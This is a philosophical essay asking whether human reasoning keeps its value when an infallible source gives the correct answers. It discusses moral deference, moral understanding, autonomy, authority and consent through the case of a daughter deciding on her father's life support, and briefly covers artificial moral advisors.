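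One way to tell these attitudes apart is to ask whether a person would welcome being told the answer halfway through. A crossword solver would not, but Ruth would want to hear it at once. Researchers are often in between. A mathematician who has spent ten years on a conjecture may be dismayed to learn that somebody else has proved it, and still stay up all night reading the proof. If a scientist looking for a cure felt only dismay when somebody else found it, she would have forgotten about the patients.

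### Reasoning that nobody needs

The Grasshopper doubts that his Utopia would last, because he thinks most people need to believe that they are doing something useful. He imagines that without this belief they would persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better than the ones the computers supply, and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again. Eventually they would outlaw the computers, which would make their work necessary again.

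Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) examines the same problem in a future where machines can do everything better than people. In the shallow version of the problem, people would lose their jobs and keep their leisure. But much of leisure has a practical purpose too. If a drug kept people as fit as running does, and a machine could put a language directly into their brains, they would no longer need to run or study. Bostrom calls this deep redundancy. He thinks a good deal would remain, including pleasure, rich experience, activities done for their own sake, and the artificial purposes people give themselves when they play games. Other people and tradition would also provide some purposes, as when somebody wants a particular person to do something herself.

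Pleasure and games can support the claim that any good exercise of reason has some value. But that cannot be the only value people have in mind when they think Ruth loses something, because she could get that value from chess. They probably think reasoning is worth more when something important depends on it. To know whether reasoning keeps this extra value when correct answers are guaranteed, we need to know what it means for something to depend on a person's reasoning.

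In one sense, her father's treatment depends on Ruth's reasoning even with the source beside her. She weighs the question and decides on comfort care, and the doctors act on her decision. In another sense, the treatment does not depend on her reasoning, because he would have received the same care if she had never thought about it.

Suppose a man rows across a lake at night to bring a sick neighbour her medicine. This is admirable if there is no other way across. If he knows there is a bridge he could have used, his rowing is less important and is mostly exercise, even though he rows just as hard and as well and still delivers the medicine.

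A result machine that anyone can use makes everyone's efforts unnecessary, even those of people who don't use it, whereas the experience machine changes the lives only of people who get into it. An infallible source has the same effect as the result machine, so Ruth can't make her reasoning important again by declining to ask. Suits's utopians can make theirs important again by outlawing the computers, but they would be creating a need in order to meet it, like the man who makes enemies in order to have a battle.

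Being needed can add value, even though the rower's strength and skill are the same with or without the bridge. The value of a thing can depend on its relation to other things, as with Lincoln's pen, and most people would be prouder of the crossing that saved a life. The better objection is that nobody should want to preserve the need. When a vaccine wipes out a disease, the skills of the doctors who treated it become less important. They may miss the work, but they would be wrong to want the disease back.

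Reasoning well always has some value in itself, but people can get that value from many activities, and it is never enough to justify risking a wrong answer on a serious question. Reasoning is worth more when people need it, but guaranteed correct answers usually remove that need.

Human reasoning has value beyond its answers when people need a particular person to do the thinking. A widow who receives a letter of condolence wants her friend to have thought about her husband, and a better letter from a stranger would not replace it. Toboșaru (2025), in *The Socratic Imperative and Philosophical Autonomy*, raises a similar question about Socrates' claim that the unexamined life is not worth living. If examining a life is only a means to living well, somebody else could perhaps do it. But Toboșaru also suggests that a person makes her life her own by examining it, and nobody else could do that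 for her.

Ruth's father may have hoped that she would think about who he was before she let him go. If so, she has a reason to do it even if the source can answer her question, because the thinking itself is what he wanted from her. She would not be playing a game, since she could have him treated correctly first and would be putting no obstacle in the way.

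## Taking moral answers on trust

People can get understanding and mental exercise from mathematics as easily as from ethics. But Ruth's question is partly a moral one, and many philosophers think people have a special reason to work out moral questions for themselves. As evidence, they point out that it seems odd to adopt a moral opinion just because somebody else holds it.

### The stadium and the boxing match

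Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony*, describes someone on holiday who has tickets for a boxing match but doesn't know where the stadium is. A friend he considers reliable tells him it is on 21st Street, and he sets off that way. She then asks what he is going to see, and when he tells her, she says it is morally wrong to watch boxing. He believes that too and goes back to his hotel. Only his second act of trust seems strange. "A friend told me" is a perfectly good reason to give for thinking the stadium is on 21st Street, but it sounds like a joke as a reason for thinking it's wrong to watch boxing.

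Philosophers call the second act pure moral deference. Fletcher quotes Sarah McGrath's definition from *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), in which the person who defers treats the other as having "purely moral information that one lacks". If the friend had told him how often boxers suffer brain damage, and he had drawn his own conclusion, he would have been deferring about medicine. Deference is also impure when the adviser is merely thinking more clearly. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* (Davia and Palmira, 2015) gives the example of a teacher who is angry with a disruptive student and asks a calmer colleague what grade the student's paper deserves. One of McGrath's own examples of pure deference is a person who knows everything his friend knows about the death penalty, has thought about it carefully, and either finds it permissible or can't decide. He then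 judges it wrong solely because his friend says so.

Much of what Ruth learns from her source is factual, including her father's prognosis and what he would have chosen. If his wishes should settle the question, taking the source's answer on trust is much like asking the way to the stadium. Howell sees nothing wrong with deferring about facts. He is somewhat troubled when a person asks a priest to weigh values that the two of them share, and most troubled when she asks the priest which values to have. Ruth would be doing the last of these if she had no idea whether a few years of dependence are worth living and adopted the source's view.

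### Whether there is anything to pass on

McGrath presented the oddity of taking moral answers on trust as a puzzle for moral realists, who think that moral questions have correct answers whatever anyone believes. Davia and Palmira set out the reasoning. If realism is true, some people should know more about morality than others, just as some know more about geography, and there should be nothing suspicious about taking their word. But taking their word does seem suspicious, which counts against realism. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath aimed to show how hard the puzzle is and did not claim to have a definitive solution.

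Anti-realists explain the oddness by saying that there is no moral knowledge for the friend to pass on. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, gives two reasons to reject this explanation. First, taking someone's word would still be useful if it gave people true or better justified beliefs that fell short of knowledge, so anti-realists must also deny that there are any such beliefs. Second, anyone who did deny this should stop making moral judgments altogether, whereas people who find the boxing case odd want the man to make up his own mind.

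Fletcher describes a better explanation along these lines. Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgments resemble desires or feelings more than beliefs. Nobody can resent a stranger without knowing what the stranger did, just because a trustworthy friend says resentment is appropriate. If judging that boxing is wrong is a feeling like resentment, the man can't easily get it from his friend. Fletcher points out that it is similarly odd to judge a painting beautiful because somebody said so, and the same explanation could cover that case.

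People who believe in moral truths can use the idea too. In *Moral Deference*, Enoch traces the unease to the emotions that often accompany moral judgments, which respond to what in particular is bad about an action and not to the bare fact that it is bad. This is plausible, but it implies that the man lacks a feeling. He could go to the match after all, see a boxer knocked unconscious and feel sick, and so gain what he lacked without any reasoning.

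Another possibility is that people are only unsure whom to trust. Davia and Palmira argue that two people who have the same facts and think equally clearly are equals, and that preferring an equal's opinion to one's own is suspicious. Howell considers the related suggestion that widespread moral disagreement may make advisers hard to trust. He answers that almost everyone agrees it is wrong to torture people for fun, yet someone who had to take this on trust would trouble us more than someone who deferred on a controversial question. Neither suggestion applies to Ruth, because her source is not her equal and she knows that it is right.

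### Acting for the right reasons

Hills thinks that people who defer on moral questions can gain knowledge but usually miss moral understanding, which she explains as a set of six abilities. If Ruth understands why it is right to withdraw the ventilator, and the reason is that her father dreaded dependence and could never recover enough to escape it, then in suitable circumstances she can:

1. follow somebody else's explanation of why it is right;
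2. explain it in her own words;
3. work out that it is right from the facts about her father;
4. reach the correct conclusion about a similar patient, such as one who never minded being looked after;
5. give the correct explanation when told only that withdrawal is right;
6. give the correct explanation for the similar patient too.

Hills compares this to knowing how to do something. People develop the abilities by practising, so a bare verdict seldom passes them on.

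One of Hills's reasons for valuing moral understanding is that it leads to correct judgments in new cases, but a permanent supply of correct answers would make it unnecessary for that purpose. Her other reason is moral worth, which an action has when it is right and the person does it for the right reasons. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and held that only the dutiful one's action has moral worth. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told him it was right. He may have good motives, but he is not responding to what makes it right, such as the money belonging to the customer. She concludes that his action is right but lacks moral worth.

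In *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, an August 2026 talk, McGrath defends a similar explanation, that pure deference leaves people unable to do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. If she and Hills are correct, deference loses something even when it leads to the same answer. Ruth's father gets the same care either way, but only a daughter who deliberates chooses it for the reasons that make it right for him.

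Howell objects that people can act for the right reason on a belief they took on trust. In his example, Sally and Bobby both learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said so, and Sally tells it because lying is wrong. Howell thinks Sally acts for the right reason, even though she learned it from the priest. Hills could reply that Sally has to respond to whatever makes lying wrong, perhaps that it misleads people who trust her. The reply is fair, but someone who defers can still respond to much of what matters. Ruth asks the source because she loves her father and wants him treated well. She doesn't see how his dread of dependence bears on the choice, but she is much closer to acting for the right reasons than a daughter who asks to look respectable. Moral worth probably comes in degrees, and Ruth probably loses only some of it by deferring.

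Ruth may lose neither understanding nor moral worth if the source explains its answer. Boyd argues in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* that being told something can give a person moral understanding when she draws significantly on her own background knowledge to take it in. Ruth could then act on the reasons the source gave her, so the arguments from understanding and moral worth apply only to answers given without reasons.

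### An app that is always right

Howell doubts that the problem with deferring is a lack of understanding, and he imagines several users of his infallible app to show why. Sam has written two excellent dissertations, one defending utilitarianism and the other attacking it, and can explain what either side would say about almost any case. He can't decide which side is right, so he asks the app, which answers "utilitarianism". He concludes that he should kill a healthy man and use his organs to save five others. If the app is right, Sam understands why as well as anyone does and has all six of Hills's abilities, but Howell still finds something wrong with him. Urkel is worse off, because he knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions and must ask the app whether it is bad to cause unnecessary pain.

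Ursula has no philosophical training. She is bad at explaining her actions and cannot follow a sophisticated moral argument, but she reliably does the right thing, feels as she should about it and gives other people good advice. She lacks most of the abilities Hills describes, but Howell finds her very admirable.

Howell concludes that the trouble with deference lies in the person's character. Someone who always consults the app has one important virtue, since she wants to get morality right, but her honesty and generosity contribute nothing to her judgments. Howell also thinks virtue requires a person's judgments, feelings and actions to fit together, and beliefs she takes from others may not fit with the rest of her character. As Hills explains his view, a person who learns from someone else that she ought to help the needy may know it and still have no desire to help them.

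Hills replies that beliefs people reach by themselves can be just as isolated. A man may simply see that he ought to help the needy and not care very much, while a woman who learns this from a friend may find that it fits everything else she believes. Taking her friend's word could also be her first step towards becoming more generous.

Even if Howell is right, his account is a poor defence of reasoning, because he values a moral sensitivity that some people exercise by thinking hard and others by noticing that a neighbour looks unwell. Ursula has this sensitivity, which he thinks deferring people lack, but she hardly reasons, at least not in a way she could set out. Sam, by contrast, reasons superbly. Ruth's question doesn't reveal much of a gap in her character either. Someone who needs an app to tell her that cruelty is bad has something wrong with her, but kind and honest people disagree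 about when to withdraw a ventilator.

### Twenty years later

In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen thinks the debate has focused too much on how people first acquire their moral beliefs. Suppose a woman learns from a friend how far arctic foxes range in Kamchatka, and also that hunting them to extinction would be wrong. Nobody will mind if, twenty years later, she still believes the fact about their range only because her friend told her. But Knutzen finds it disappointing if her friend's word is still her only reason for the moral belief. Her belief is no less justified than it was at first, but she still hasn't made it her own.

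Knutzen therefore proposes a presumption that people should think moral questions through for themselves. Urgency, a lack of ability or a better use of the time can override the presumption. It keeps some force even then, which would explain why people feel uneasy about deference they think was justified. Knutzen finds the ideal behind the presumption in the way adults raise children. A parent may be disappointed when a child adopts a correct moral view from her teachers without thinking it through. If the child has thought hard and reached a false view, the parent may worry about the view but not about her independence of mind.

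Parents' behavior is weak evidence that independence has value apart from its results. Parents know that they won't always be there and that their children will meet bad advisers, so they would teach independence even if they only wanted good conduct. If there were an infallible source of moral answers, they might not bother, and that wouldn't obviously be a mistake. Knutzen accepts that the ideal of independence needs defending before it can justify unease about taking moral answers on trust. According to McGrath, Williamson (2025) is more dismissive and treats this unease as a parochial preference for autonomy that calls for therapy rather than a theory.

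### When other people bear the risk

The best-known defence of moral deference is Enoch's *A defense of moral deference* (2014). Enoch argues that because moral mistakes do harm, people have a duty to minimise the risk of acting wrongly, at least when other things are equal. If a person can reduce that risk by deferring to somebody with better moral judgment, deferring may be admirable and even morally required.

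Suppose Anna works for a delivery firm. A colleague makes her promise to keep a secret, then tells her that he has blacked out twice at the wheel and that his doctor expects it to happen again. He needs the job. Anna has all the relevant facts and is neither fond of him nor hostile, but she doesn't know whether her promise matters more than the danger to strangers. She thinks about it for a week, decides that she has to keep her word and says nothing. A few days later he blacks out while driving and kills a cyclist. Anna had an older friend who she knew had better judgment about such conflicts. If she had asked, the friend would have told her to report him at once. Anna would have done it without seeing why her promise didn't bind her, and the cyclist would still be alive.

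A single accident could be bad luck, so suppose that Anna gets questions like this right 80 times in a hundred and her friend 98 times. If Anna always works out the answer herself, she makes 20 mistakes in a hundred instead of the two she would make by trusting her friend, and other people suffer from the extra 18. In return, she makes at most 80 decisions for the right reasons. She gains no such benefit from her mistakes, because nobody can understand why a wrong answer is right, and a wrong action has no moral worth on Hills's definition.

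Anna would have done the same thing on her friend's word in nearly all of those 80 decisions, but making them herself is still better in one respect, because she knows why she is acting. But she can't tell beforehand which of her conclusions are mistaken, and the cyclists never agreed to risk their lives for her moral development. Their safety matters more than the benefit to her. She can also recover part of that benefit by reporting her colleague first and asking her friend to explain afterwards.

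The case for deferring is weaker when less is at stake. If the man with the boxing tickets thinks for himself and wrongly decides to go, one evening at a match probably does little harm, so he can reasonably prefer to make up his own mind. But according to Sreenivasan (2015), Enoch argues in *A Plea for Moral Deference* that working out the answer can never be the best option for somebody who is more likely to be right if she defers. Knutzen finds such a sweeping rule implausible, though he agrees that refusing to defer can be reckless. Ruth has much less freedom to decide for herself than the man with the tickets, because her father would suffer for her mistake.

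### Asking for advice

Paulina Sliwa thinks nothing is wrong with moral deference, so these benefits have nothing to outweigh. In her best-known example, which Boyd quotes, a man sees a child drowning in a lake and can't decide whether saving the child is worth ruining his expensive new suit. He phones a friend, who tells him to save the child, and he does. Sliwa thinks the troubling part of cases like this is the person's ignorance of something so basic, and that he is right to remedy it by asking. She also criticises the distinction Hills and McGrath both draw between deferring to people and taking their advice. Friends often ask each other whether they owe somebody an apology, and few people find that suspicious.

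Hills reports a more ordinary case from Karen Jones. Peter is committed to opposing sexism and racism and can recognise blatant examples, but he is bad at spotting subtler ones. When women he knows call some would-be members of their group sexist, he can't see what they mean, even after they point to their evidence. Jones thinks he should take their word for it, because if he waits until he understands, the women will have to live with the consequences.

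Sliwa's explanation works well for the drowning child and for Urkel, but less well for boxing and the death penalty, where uncertainty is not a sign of a defective character. Anyone who finds those last two cases odd too will want a further explanation, though the oddity is slight and some people may not feel it at all.

Sreenivasan makes the most thorough case for deference. He imagines a host whose poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview and has asked to stay. The host's flat is tiny, so he could offer the floor, pay for a modest hotel or ask a friend with more space. He has no idea whether generosity requires him to pay for the hotel. His friend Gina, a model of generosity, says it doesn't, and he takes her word for it without seeing why.

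Sreenivasan argues that if the host can't understand the answer, his only alternatives to deferring are guessing and doing nothing. Neither would give him any understanding, so the value of understanding gives him no reason not to defer. If he could and should have worked out the answer, his fault was not bothering to, and he would have been equally at fault if he had guessed. Sreenivasan therefore finds no objection to deference itself in either case.

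Sreenivasan's argument is convincing when understanding is out of reach. When it is within reach, his conclusion is correct, but he concedes most of what the critics need, because they can say that the host passed up a better option. He agrees that it is in some sense better not to have to defer, and that people who defer plausibly miss moral understanding. He denies only that this is a reason to criticise them. So even a firm defender of deference accepts that moral reasoning can offer something that a correct answer does not.

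### Moral advice from machines

When Howell imagined his app, nobody could type a moral question into a phone and get a reply composed by a machine. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, review proposals for "artificial moral advisors" that would do this well. They cite Landes and colleagues' (2025) distinction between systems that act as moral authorities and "inspiration machines", which develop the user's own reasoning through Socratic questioning. Hills and McGrath have reason to prefer inspiration machines, because a person who has to answer questions about her reasons may come to act on them.

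A personal adviser that works from the user's own values, like the priest whom Howell's believer treats as a calculator, may not avoid the problem. Leuenberger warned in 2025 that such an adviser would extrapolate cautiously from what the user already believes and leave her less room to develop, and therefore prefers a general adviser that exposes people to competing views. A personal adviser could also give the user a verdict that follows perfectly from her own values without explaining how it follows. The verdict might be authentically hers, but she still couldn't act on the reasons for it. McGrath argues that her explanation of what is wrong with deference handles cases of artificial advisers better than recent accounts based on authenticity do.

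Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have built a prototype, CONSIDER, that presents users with a serious case against their view on a divisive moral question. It draws on Mill's defence of disagreement and is meant to help people clarify their own values without straining relations with a neighbour. The researchers describe its design and risks but leave open how well it works.

They also point out a problem with studies that test whether chatbots can moderate people's political opinions. In these studies, success means that participants move towards the middle of a rating scale. But somebody who goes from 7 to 4 on immigration after a short conversation may have reconsidered the question, grown tired or deferred to a machine that sounded authoritative, and the rating would be the same in each case. Researchers could learn more by using Hills's list to ask participants to explain their new opinion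 in their own words and then apply it to a case that the chatbot never mentioned.

Enoch's argument applies to these systems too. A duty to minimise the risk of wrongdoing requires people to defer to a machine only when they have good reason to think its moral judgment is better than theirs, and rules out deferring when they have good reason to think it is worse.

Moral advice without reasons has another drawback, which partly affects other people. McGrath (2023) observes that we generally expect people to be able to give reasons for their moral views, and that someone who has only an expert's word for a view cannot. Suppose Ruth's brother arrives from abroad after the doctors have withdrawn the ventilator and asks her why. She can tell him that a source that is never wrong said it was right. That is excellent evidence, and he may accept it, but he probably wanted a reason that had to do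 with their father.

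## The right to decide for oneself

Ruth's brother might also complain that nobody asked him. He may agree with the treatment and accept every reason for it, and still think he should have had a say. This complaint does not depend on the outcome being worse for him. A man who secretly reads his sister's diary wrongs her even if she never finds out and nothing comes of it. If people have a right to decide some matters for themselves, someone who decides for them may wrong them in the same way, however good the decision is.

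### Kant's guardians

In *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Immanuel Kant defined enlightenment as people's exit from an immaturity they have brought on themselves. By immaturity he meant the inability to use one's own understanding without somebody else's guidance. People bring it on themselves when they have the intelligence to think but lack the courage. Kant described a man who has a book to understand for him, a pastor to have a conscience for him and a doctor to judge his diet, and who sees no need to think as long as he can pay. He wrote that guardians gladly take over the thinking and warn people that it is dangerous to walk alone, but he thought people would learn to walk after a few falls.

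Kant's motto was to have the courage to use one's own understanding, but in practice he asked only that people be free to criticise anything in writing before the reading public, and he accepted that they must often obey. An army officer must carry out an order he thinks foolish, and a citizen must pay taxes he thinks unjust, but both may publish their objections. Kant could therefore have accepted a wise authority that gave a great many orders, provided that people could say publicly what they thought of them.

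Much of Kant's case for this freedom assumes that authorities make mistakes. He denied, for example, that a synod of clergymen could bind its members forever to a fixed creed, because one age may not prevent the next from extending its knowledge and clearing away errors. If everybody knew that a creed was free of errors, the next age would have none to clear away. But Kant also wrote that to renounce enlightenment altogether, even for oneself, violates "the sacred rights of mankind", and he hoped that governments would come to treat people in accordance with their dignity, as more than machines. If these claims are true, they hold even against an authority that never errs, but Kant hardly argued for them in the essay.

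The law of Kant's time provides a clearer case. His translator, James Schmidt, notes that the German word for immaturity was also a legal term that covered women of every age, who needed a guardian to represent them in legal proceedings. A widow might have had an honest and clever guardian who brought exactly the lawsuits she would have brought. She would have lost no money, but most readers today will think that the law wronged her.

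Part of the wrong done to the widow was the insult of treating her as a child because she was a woman. If the law had given every adult, men included, an equally good guardian, nobody could have complained of being singled out, but everyone could still have complained that someone else was conducting their lawsuits without their permission. That complaint is milder than the widow's, but it seems to have some merit.

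### Respecting reason and promoting it

People who value reasoning may want as much of it as possible to happen, or they may want to avoid overriding the reason of the people they deal with. Philosophers call the first attitude promoting a value and the second respecting it. The two attitudes often lead to the same conduct. For example, explaining something to Ruth exercises her mind and also treats her as someone who can follow an explanation.

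Promoting her reasoning and respecting her right to decide conflict if the hospital hides the source from her so that she will have to think for herself. Hiding it treats an adult like a pupil who has to finish her exercises. To respect her, the hospital would tell her about the source and let her choose whether to use it. The two also conflict if the hospital secretly takes the decision away from ten families and uses the time it saves to help fifty others think theirs through. More people reason as a result, but the ten families still have a grievance, and the benefit to the fifty doesn't answer it.

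Respect can therefore explain both why Ruth may ask the source and why the source may not simply act without her. It would be hard to explain both if the value of reasoning lay only in its exercise, since a perfectionist who wanted to maximise that exercise might have to discourage Ruth from asking.

In *Teaching Children How to Think*, Franklin-Hall similarly describes respect for persons as influencing them through persuasion, explanation and justification, and trying to avoid coercion, deception and manipulation, which undermine their ability to make up their own minds. He thinks respect also requires promoting that ability to some extent. There is little point in offering reasons to someone who can't tell good ones from bad ones, so a society that owes its members reasons also has to teach its children to reason.

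He prefers this argument to the more common one that rational reflection is the most reliable way to find out how to live. Engineers can reliably calculate the drag on a wing, but it does not follow that everyone should design their own aeroplane. Like Mill's argument from fallibility, the common argument gives Ruth no reason to think for herself once she has an infallible source, though the duty not to manipulate her would remain.

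This duty does not require the source to give reasons with every answer. If Ruth asks for a verdict and gets one, she may be missing understanding or moral worth, but nobody has coerced, deceived or manipulated her.

### Raz's two conditions

Legitimate authorities give orders as well as answers, and many people think they sometimes have to obey these orders. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz tried to explain how subjecting one's will to somebody else's could be justified. He called his theory the service conception because it holds that an authority is legitimate only if it serves the people under it.

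Raz distinguished authority from advice. As Kirby (2017) explains in *The Service Conception*, a legitimate command gives a person a reason to obey and a second reason not to act on certain considerations against obeying. A patient weighs a friend's advice along with everything else she knows, while a soldier under a legitimate order is supposed to stop weighing and obey.

An authority has to meet two main conditions. The first, the normal justification thesis, is that a person conforms better to the reasons that already apply to her if she tries to follow the authority than if she doesn't. The second, the independence condition, is that conforming to those reasons matters more, in that kind of case, than deciding for herself. Raz also required the authority to base its commands on the same reasons, so a doctor's orders have to serve the patient's health and not the hospital's budget.

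Suppose a patient on a blood thinner gets the dose wrong one week in five when she sets it herself, while her clinic never gets it wrong. The clinic easily meets the first condition. It also meets the second, because hardly anyone thinks there is much value in choosing one's own dose.

Now suppose she asks an equally reliable adviser which career to follow. The adviser again meets the first condition, but reasonable people will disagree about the second. Some will say she should take the best career she can get, and others that people should choose their own careers even if they choose a little worse. Most people in the West would say the second condition fails for marriage, but a daughter in a family where parents have always chosen their children's spouses might sincerely say it holds.

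A crude formula shows how the two conditions differ. Let *p* be a person's own chance of making a mistake, *c* how bad the mistake would be, and *v* the value of deciding for herself. An infallible adviser meets the first condition whenever *p* × *c* is greater than zero, and the second whenever *p* × *c* is greater than *v*. Raz did not treat these values as quantities on a single scale, and perhaps nobody should. But if deciding had no value apart from its results, *v* would always be zero, and the second condition would never rule out an authority that the first allowed. The second condition therefore allows that deciding may matter in itself, but does not establish whether it does or how much.

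He thinks it does because he sees autonomy as part of a good life. Kirby quotes his description of autonomous people as "part creators of their own moral world". By taking up projects and relationships, they partly determine what is valuable for them. A woman who commits herself to nursing gains reasons to care about a hospital ward. This is true, but she could commit herself just as fully if the adviser had picked nursing for her. People often come to love work they fell into by accident, so commitment could create these reasons even when the person did not choose the work.

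Robert Paul Wolff, a philosophical anarchist, would reject the whole scheme because he claims that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. Gur (2024) contrasts this claim with Raz's view in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*. Raz replied that a person can use her own judgment to decide that someone else should direct her, just as she uses it to rely on a technical device. So Ruth can follow the source and remain self-reliant, since she used her own judgment to decide to follow it.

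Kirby points out that this reply works only if people must have a reliable belief that the authority meets Raz's conditions. Otherwise an authority could be legitimate over someone who saw no reason to follow it and was only afraid of punishment. But Raz also defended governments that promote a good life on the basis of true beliefs about it, and Kirby thinks this defence works only if citizens need *not* believe that the authority is legitimate. He concludes that Raz has to choose between the reply and the defence. That choice determines whether an infallible source has no authority yet over someone like Ruth's brother, who has never heard of it, or has had authority over him all along without his knowing.

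### The last word

Enoch's distinction between sovereignty and nonalienation helps show what a perfect adviser could take from Ruth. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch (2023) imagines that he has a firm policy of dieting, for the sake of his health, family and work, but gives in to a dessert. He has sovereignty because nobody forces him and he has the last word. But his choice lacks nonalienation because it goes against his own deep commitments. If his son takes the dessert away, his dinner fits those commitments better, but he no longer has the last word.

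Ruth likewise makes the final decision unless the source acts on its own answer. The source does not threaten nonalienation if its answers are right by Ruth's own values, but it can if they are right by some objective standard. Suppose she has always believed that a child should never give up on a parent while any hope remains, and the source tells her, correctly, that this is a mistake in her father's case. If it gives no reason, she can follow it only by acting against one of her deepest convictions. She may do so willingly, because she is even more committed to doing what is right. Even so, following such an adviser can leave her with a life in which she hardly recognises herself, although she makes every decision in it.

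Enoch thinks that full autonomy also requires the two values to be connected, so that a choice fits a person's commitments because it is the person's own. In his example, a man who keeps kosher but finds bacon tempting eats lunch every day in a cafeteria whose owner deliberately keeps the bacon away from eye level. The man can still take the bacon, and passing it over fits his commitments. But if the placement made the difference, a proper explanation of why he passed it over has to mention the owner. The choice is still his own, but that isn't why it fits his commitments. Enoch compares him to a skilled archer who hits the bullseye by a fluke.

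The source could steer Ruth in the same way. It could have a nurse ask about her uncle's stroke on the one evening when the question was certain to remind her of what her father had said. Ruth would choose comfort care for good reasons and believe she had reached them on her own. If she asks the source outright, she knows where the answer came from and can refuse it, although asking looks like a greater surrender. She has more to complain about if the source steers her secretly, even though she does more of the thinking.

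In a draft paper that he circulated with the one on nudging, Enoch says he could let someone else choose his pension plan without any loss of autonomy, because all he wants from it is a good result, as most people do from their plumbing. But he thinks it can be reasonable to prefer a slightly worse romantic partner he has picked himself to a better one picked by his mother, even while admitting that she is the better judge. He suspects that he would lose some sovereignty by letting her decide, even though he would be the one letting her. He would like a plain account of which decisions are like the partner and which are like the pension, but does not claim to have one.

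He finds nothing similar for belief. Someone who admits that a colleague is far more likely to be right about a theorem can't sensibly cite the importance of thinking for himself as a reason to keep believing the opposite. So a right to decide is not a right to believe what one likes. Once the source has answered, Ruth cannot reasonably think that her father should stay on the ventilator. She can insist that the doctors wait for her instruction, but she could not reasonably instruct them to go against the answer, because her father would bear the consequences. Enoch's suitor, by contrast, bears the consequences of his own independence.

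Ruth's right to decide is therefore a right to give or withhold permission, even though only one answer is defensible. Many rights are like this. A patient has the right to refuse a harmless operation that would save her sight, and a surgeon who operates anyway wrongs her, even if her refusal was foolish.

### Being right and being in charge

The Greeks seem to have first used the word "autonomy" for city states that governed themselves, as Knutzen (2020) notes in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*. The citizens of a city cannot each have the last word on a common law. Each has only a share in making it and uses that share to decide for everybody else.

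The case for rule by the knowledgeable rests partly on the harm that voters can do to others. An adult who chooses the wrong career mostly harms herself, but one who votes for a ruinous war harms people who voted against it. Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), compares voters to jurors. A defendant has a right to a jury that pays attention to the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens similarly have a right not to have incompetent voters impose decisions on them. Mill, who opposed rule by even a good despot, wanted to give the better educated extra votes.

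David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) is the best-known reply. Estlund accepts that political questions can have right answers and that some people know them better than others, but he denies that this gives them a right to rule, because being right does not give a person authority over others. For example, a neighbour may know exactly how somebody ought to arrange her garden and still have no right to arrange it for her.

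Laws, unlike the garden, do not belong to one person. Here Estlund relies on the requirement that a justification for ruling be acceptable from every qualified point of view, meaning roughly every reasonable one. Even if some people are wiser, reasonable citizens can dispute any particular claim about who they are. This is a strong argument against every actual proposal for rule by the knowledgeable, but it fails against a source that everybody knows to be infallible, since nobody could reasonably dispute its wisdom.

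Estlund's own theory of authority may even favour rule by a source that never errs. He imagines a flight attendant who, after a crash, orders a passenger to help with the injured. The passenger would be wrong to refuse to take her orders, so Estlund argues that refusing does not free him from her authority. If it would be equally wrong to refuse to be governed by the unerring source, that source would have authority too. Defenders of democracy need to show that people may refuse the source's rule without doing wrong.

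In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano argues that citizens who disagree about justice can publicly treat one another as equals only by giving everyone an equal say. On this view, public deliberation has value even when it does not improve the law, because participants acknowledge that one another's judgment counts. Brennan replies that voting signifies equal standing only by convention, and that people could come to see the right to vote as they now see a medical licence, which most people lack without feeling humiliated.

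Brennan underestimates the insult. Someone without a medical licence can't treat patients, but doctors still need her permission to treat her. People with votes govern those without them whether or not they consent. Mill wrote in *Considerations on Representative Government* that people are degraded when others take unlimited power over their destiny without consulting them. He thought having a smaller say was quite different from having none.

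But equality gives no reason to prefer deliberation to the infallible source. If everyone obeys the source, no group of citizens stands above another, but none of them has any part in making their own laws. The independence condition doesn't settle whether this wrongs them, just as it didn't for careers and marriages, and the question is harder for a whole country because nobody can opt out of its laws individually.

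Raz's theory is little help here, because he judges an authority by how well it serves each person under it. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the theory cannot convincingly explain where democratic authority comes from. Other critics think Raz overlooked a special bond between governments and the people they govern. He considered whether consent or membership in a community might create that bond, but Kirby says he gave consent a very small role, in which it can help justify an authority that would otherwise fall just short.

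### Agreeing to defer

Consent seems to matter more than that when the authority is a source that a person can ignore. If Ruth asks the source to decide and can change her mind until the doctors act, its decision does not override her will. Enoch thinks it is often not wrong to influence people by methods they know about and have agreed to, although they still lose some autonomy. So a defender of the right to decide can accept that a person who freely hands control of her life to Valdman's experts may lose something good without anyone wronging her.

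Kant allowed that a man may postpone his own enlightenment for a short time, in matters he ought to know about, but not renounce it. Mill set a similar limit in *On Liberty*, arguing that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up. Both would object to a contract that bound Ruth to obey the source for life, but would have little reason to object to her asking it one question.

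A woman who renews a weekly arrangement with the source for forty years is a harder case. Mill's argument about slavery does not apply to her, since she is free to end the arrangement each week. Kant would probably call her lazy, and he might say she has postponed her enlightenment until it is too late. But laziness is a failing of hers, not a wrong someone else has done to her.

The deferential wife in Garnett's article, who forms hardly any interests of her own, comes from the philosopher Thomas Hill. Knutzen reports that philosophers disagree about whether she is autonomous. Gerald Dworkin holds that she can be, as long as she freely chooses her subservience, while Paul Benson and Andrea Westlund hold that her subservience is a defect in her autonomy even then. Knutzen adds that her free choice may explain why her case, unlike a slave's, does not call for outsiders to intervene. Forcing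 her to form her own opinions would bypass her reason in order to improve it.

Consent has this effect only if the person could have refused. If the hospital has dismissed every doctor willing to discuss treatment with families, Ruth's agreement to use the source means little, because she has nobody else to ask. It also means little if she agreed without knowing that the source would act on its answers and not just report them.

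Ruth decides on her father's behalf, so if he had written that he wanted the source to decide, the hospital would not wrong her by letting it do so. He left no instructions, so she can hand over only her own share of the decision. If her brother has an equal claim to decide and has never agreed to use the source, she wrongs him by letting it decide, even if he would also have chosen comfort care.

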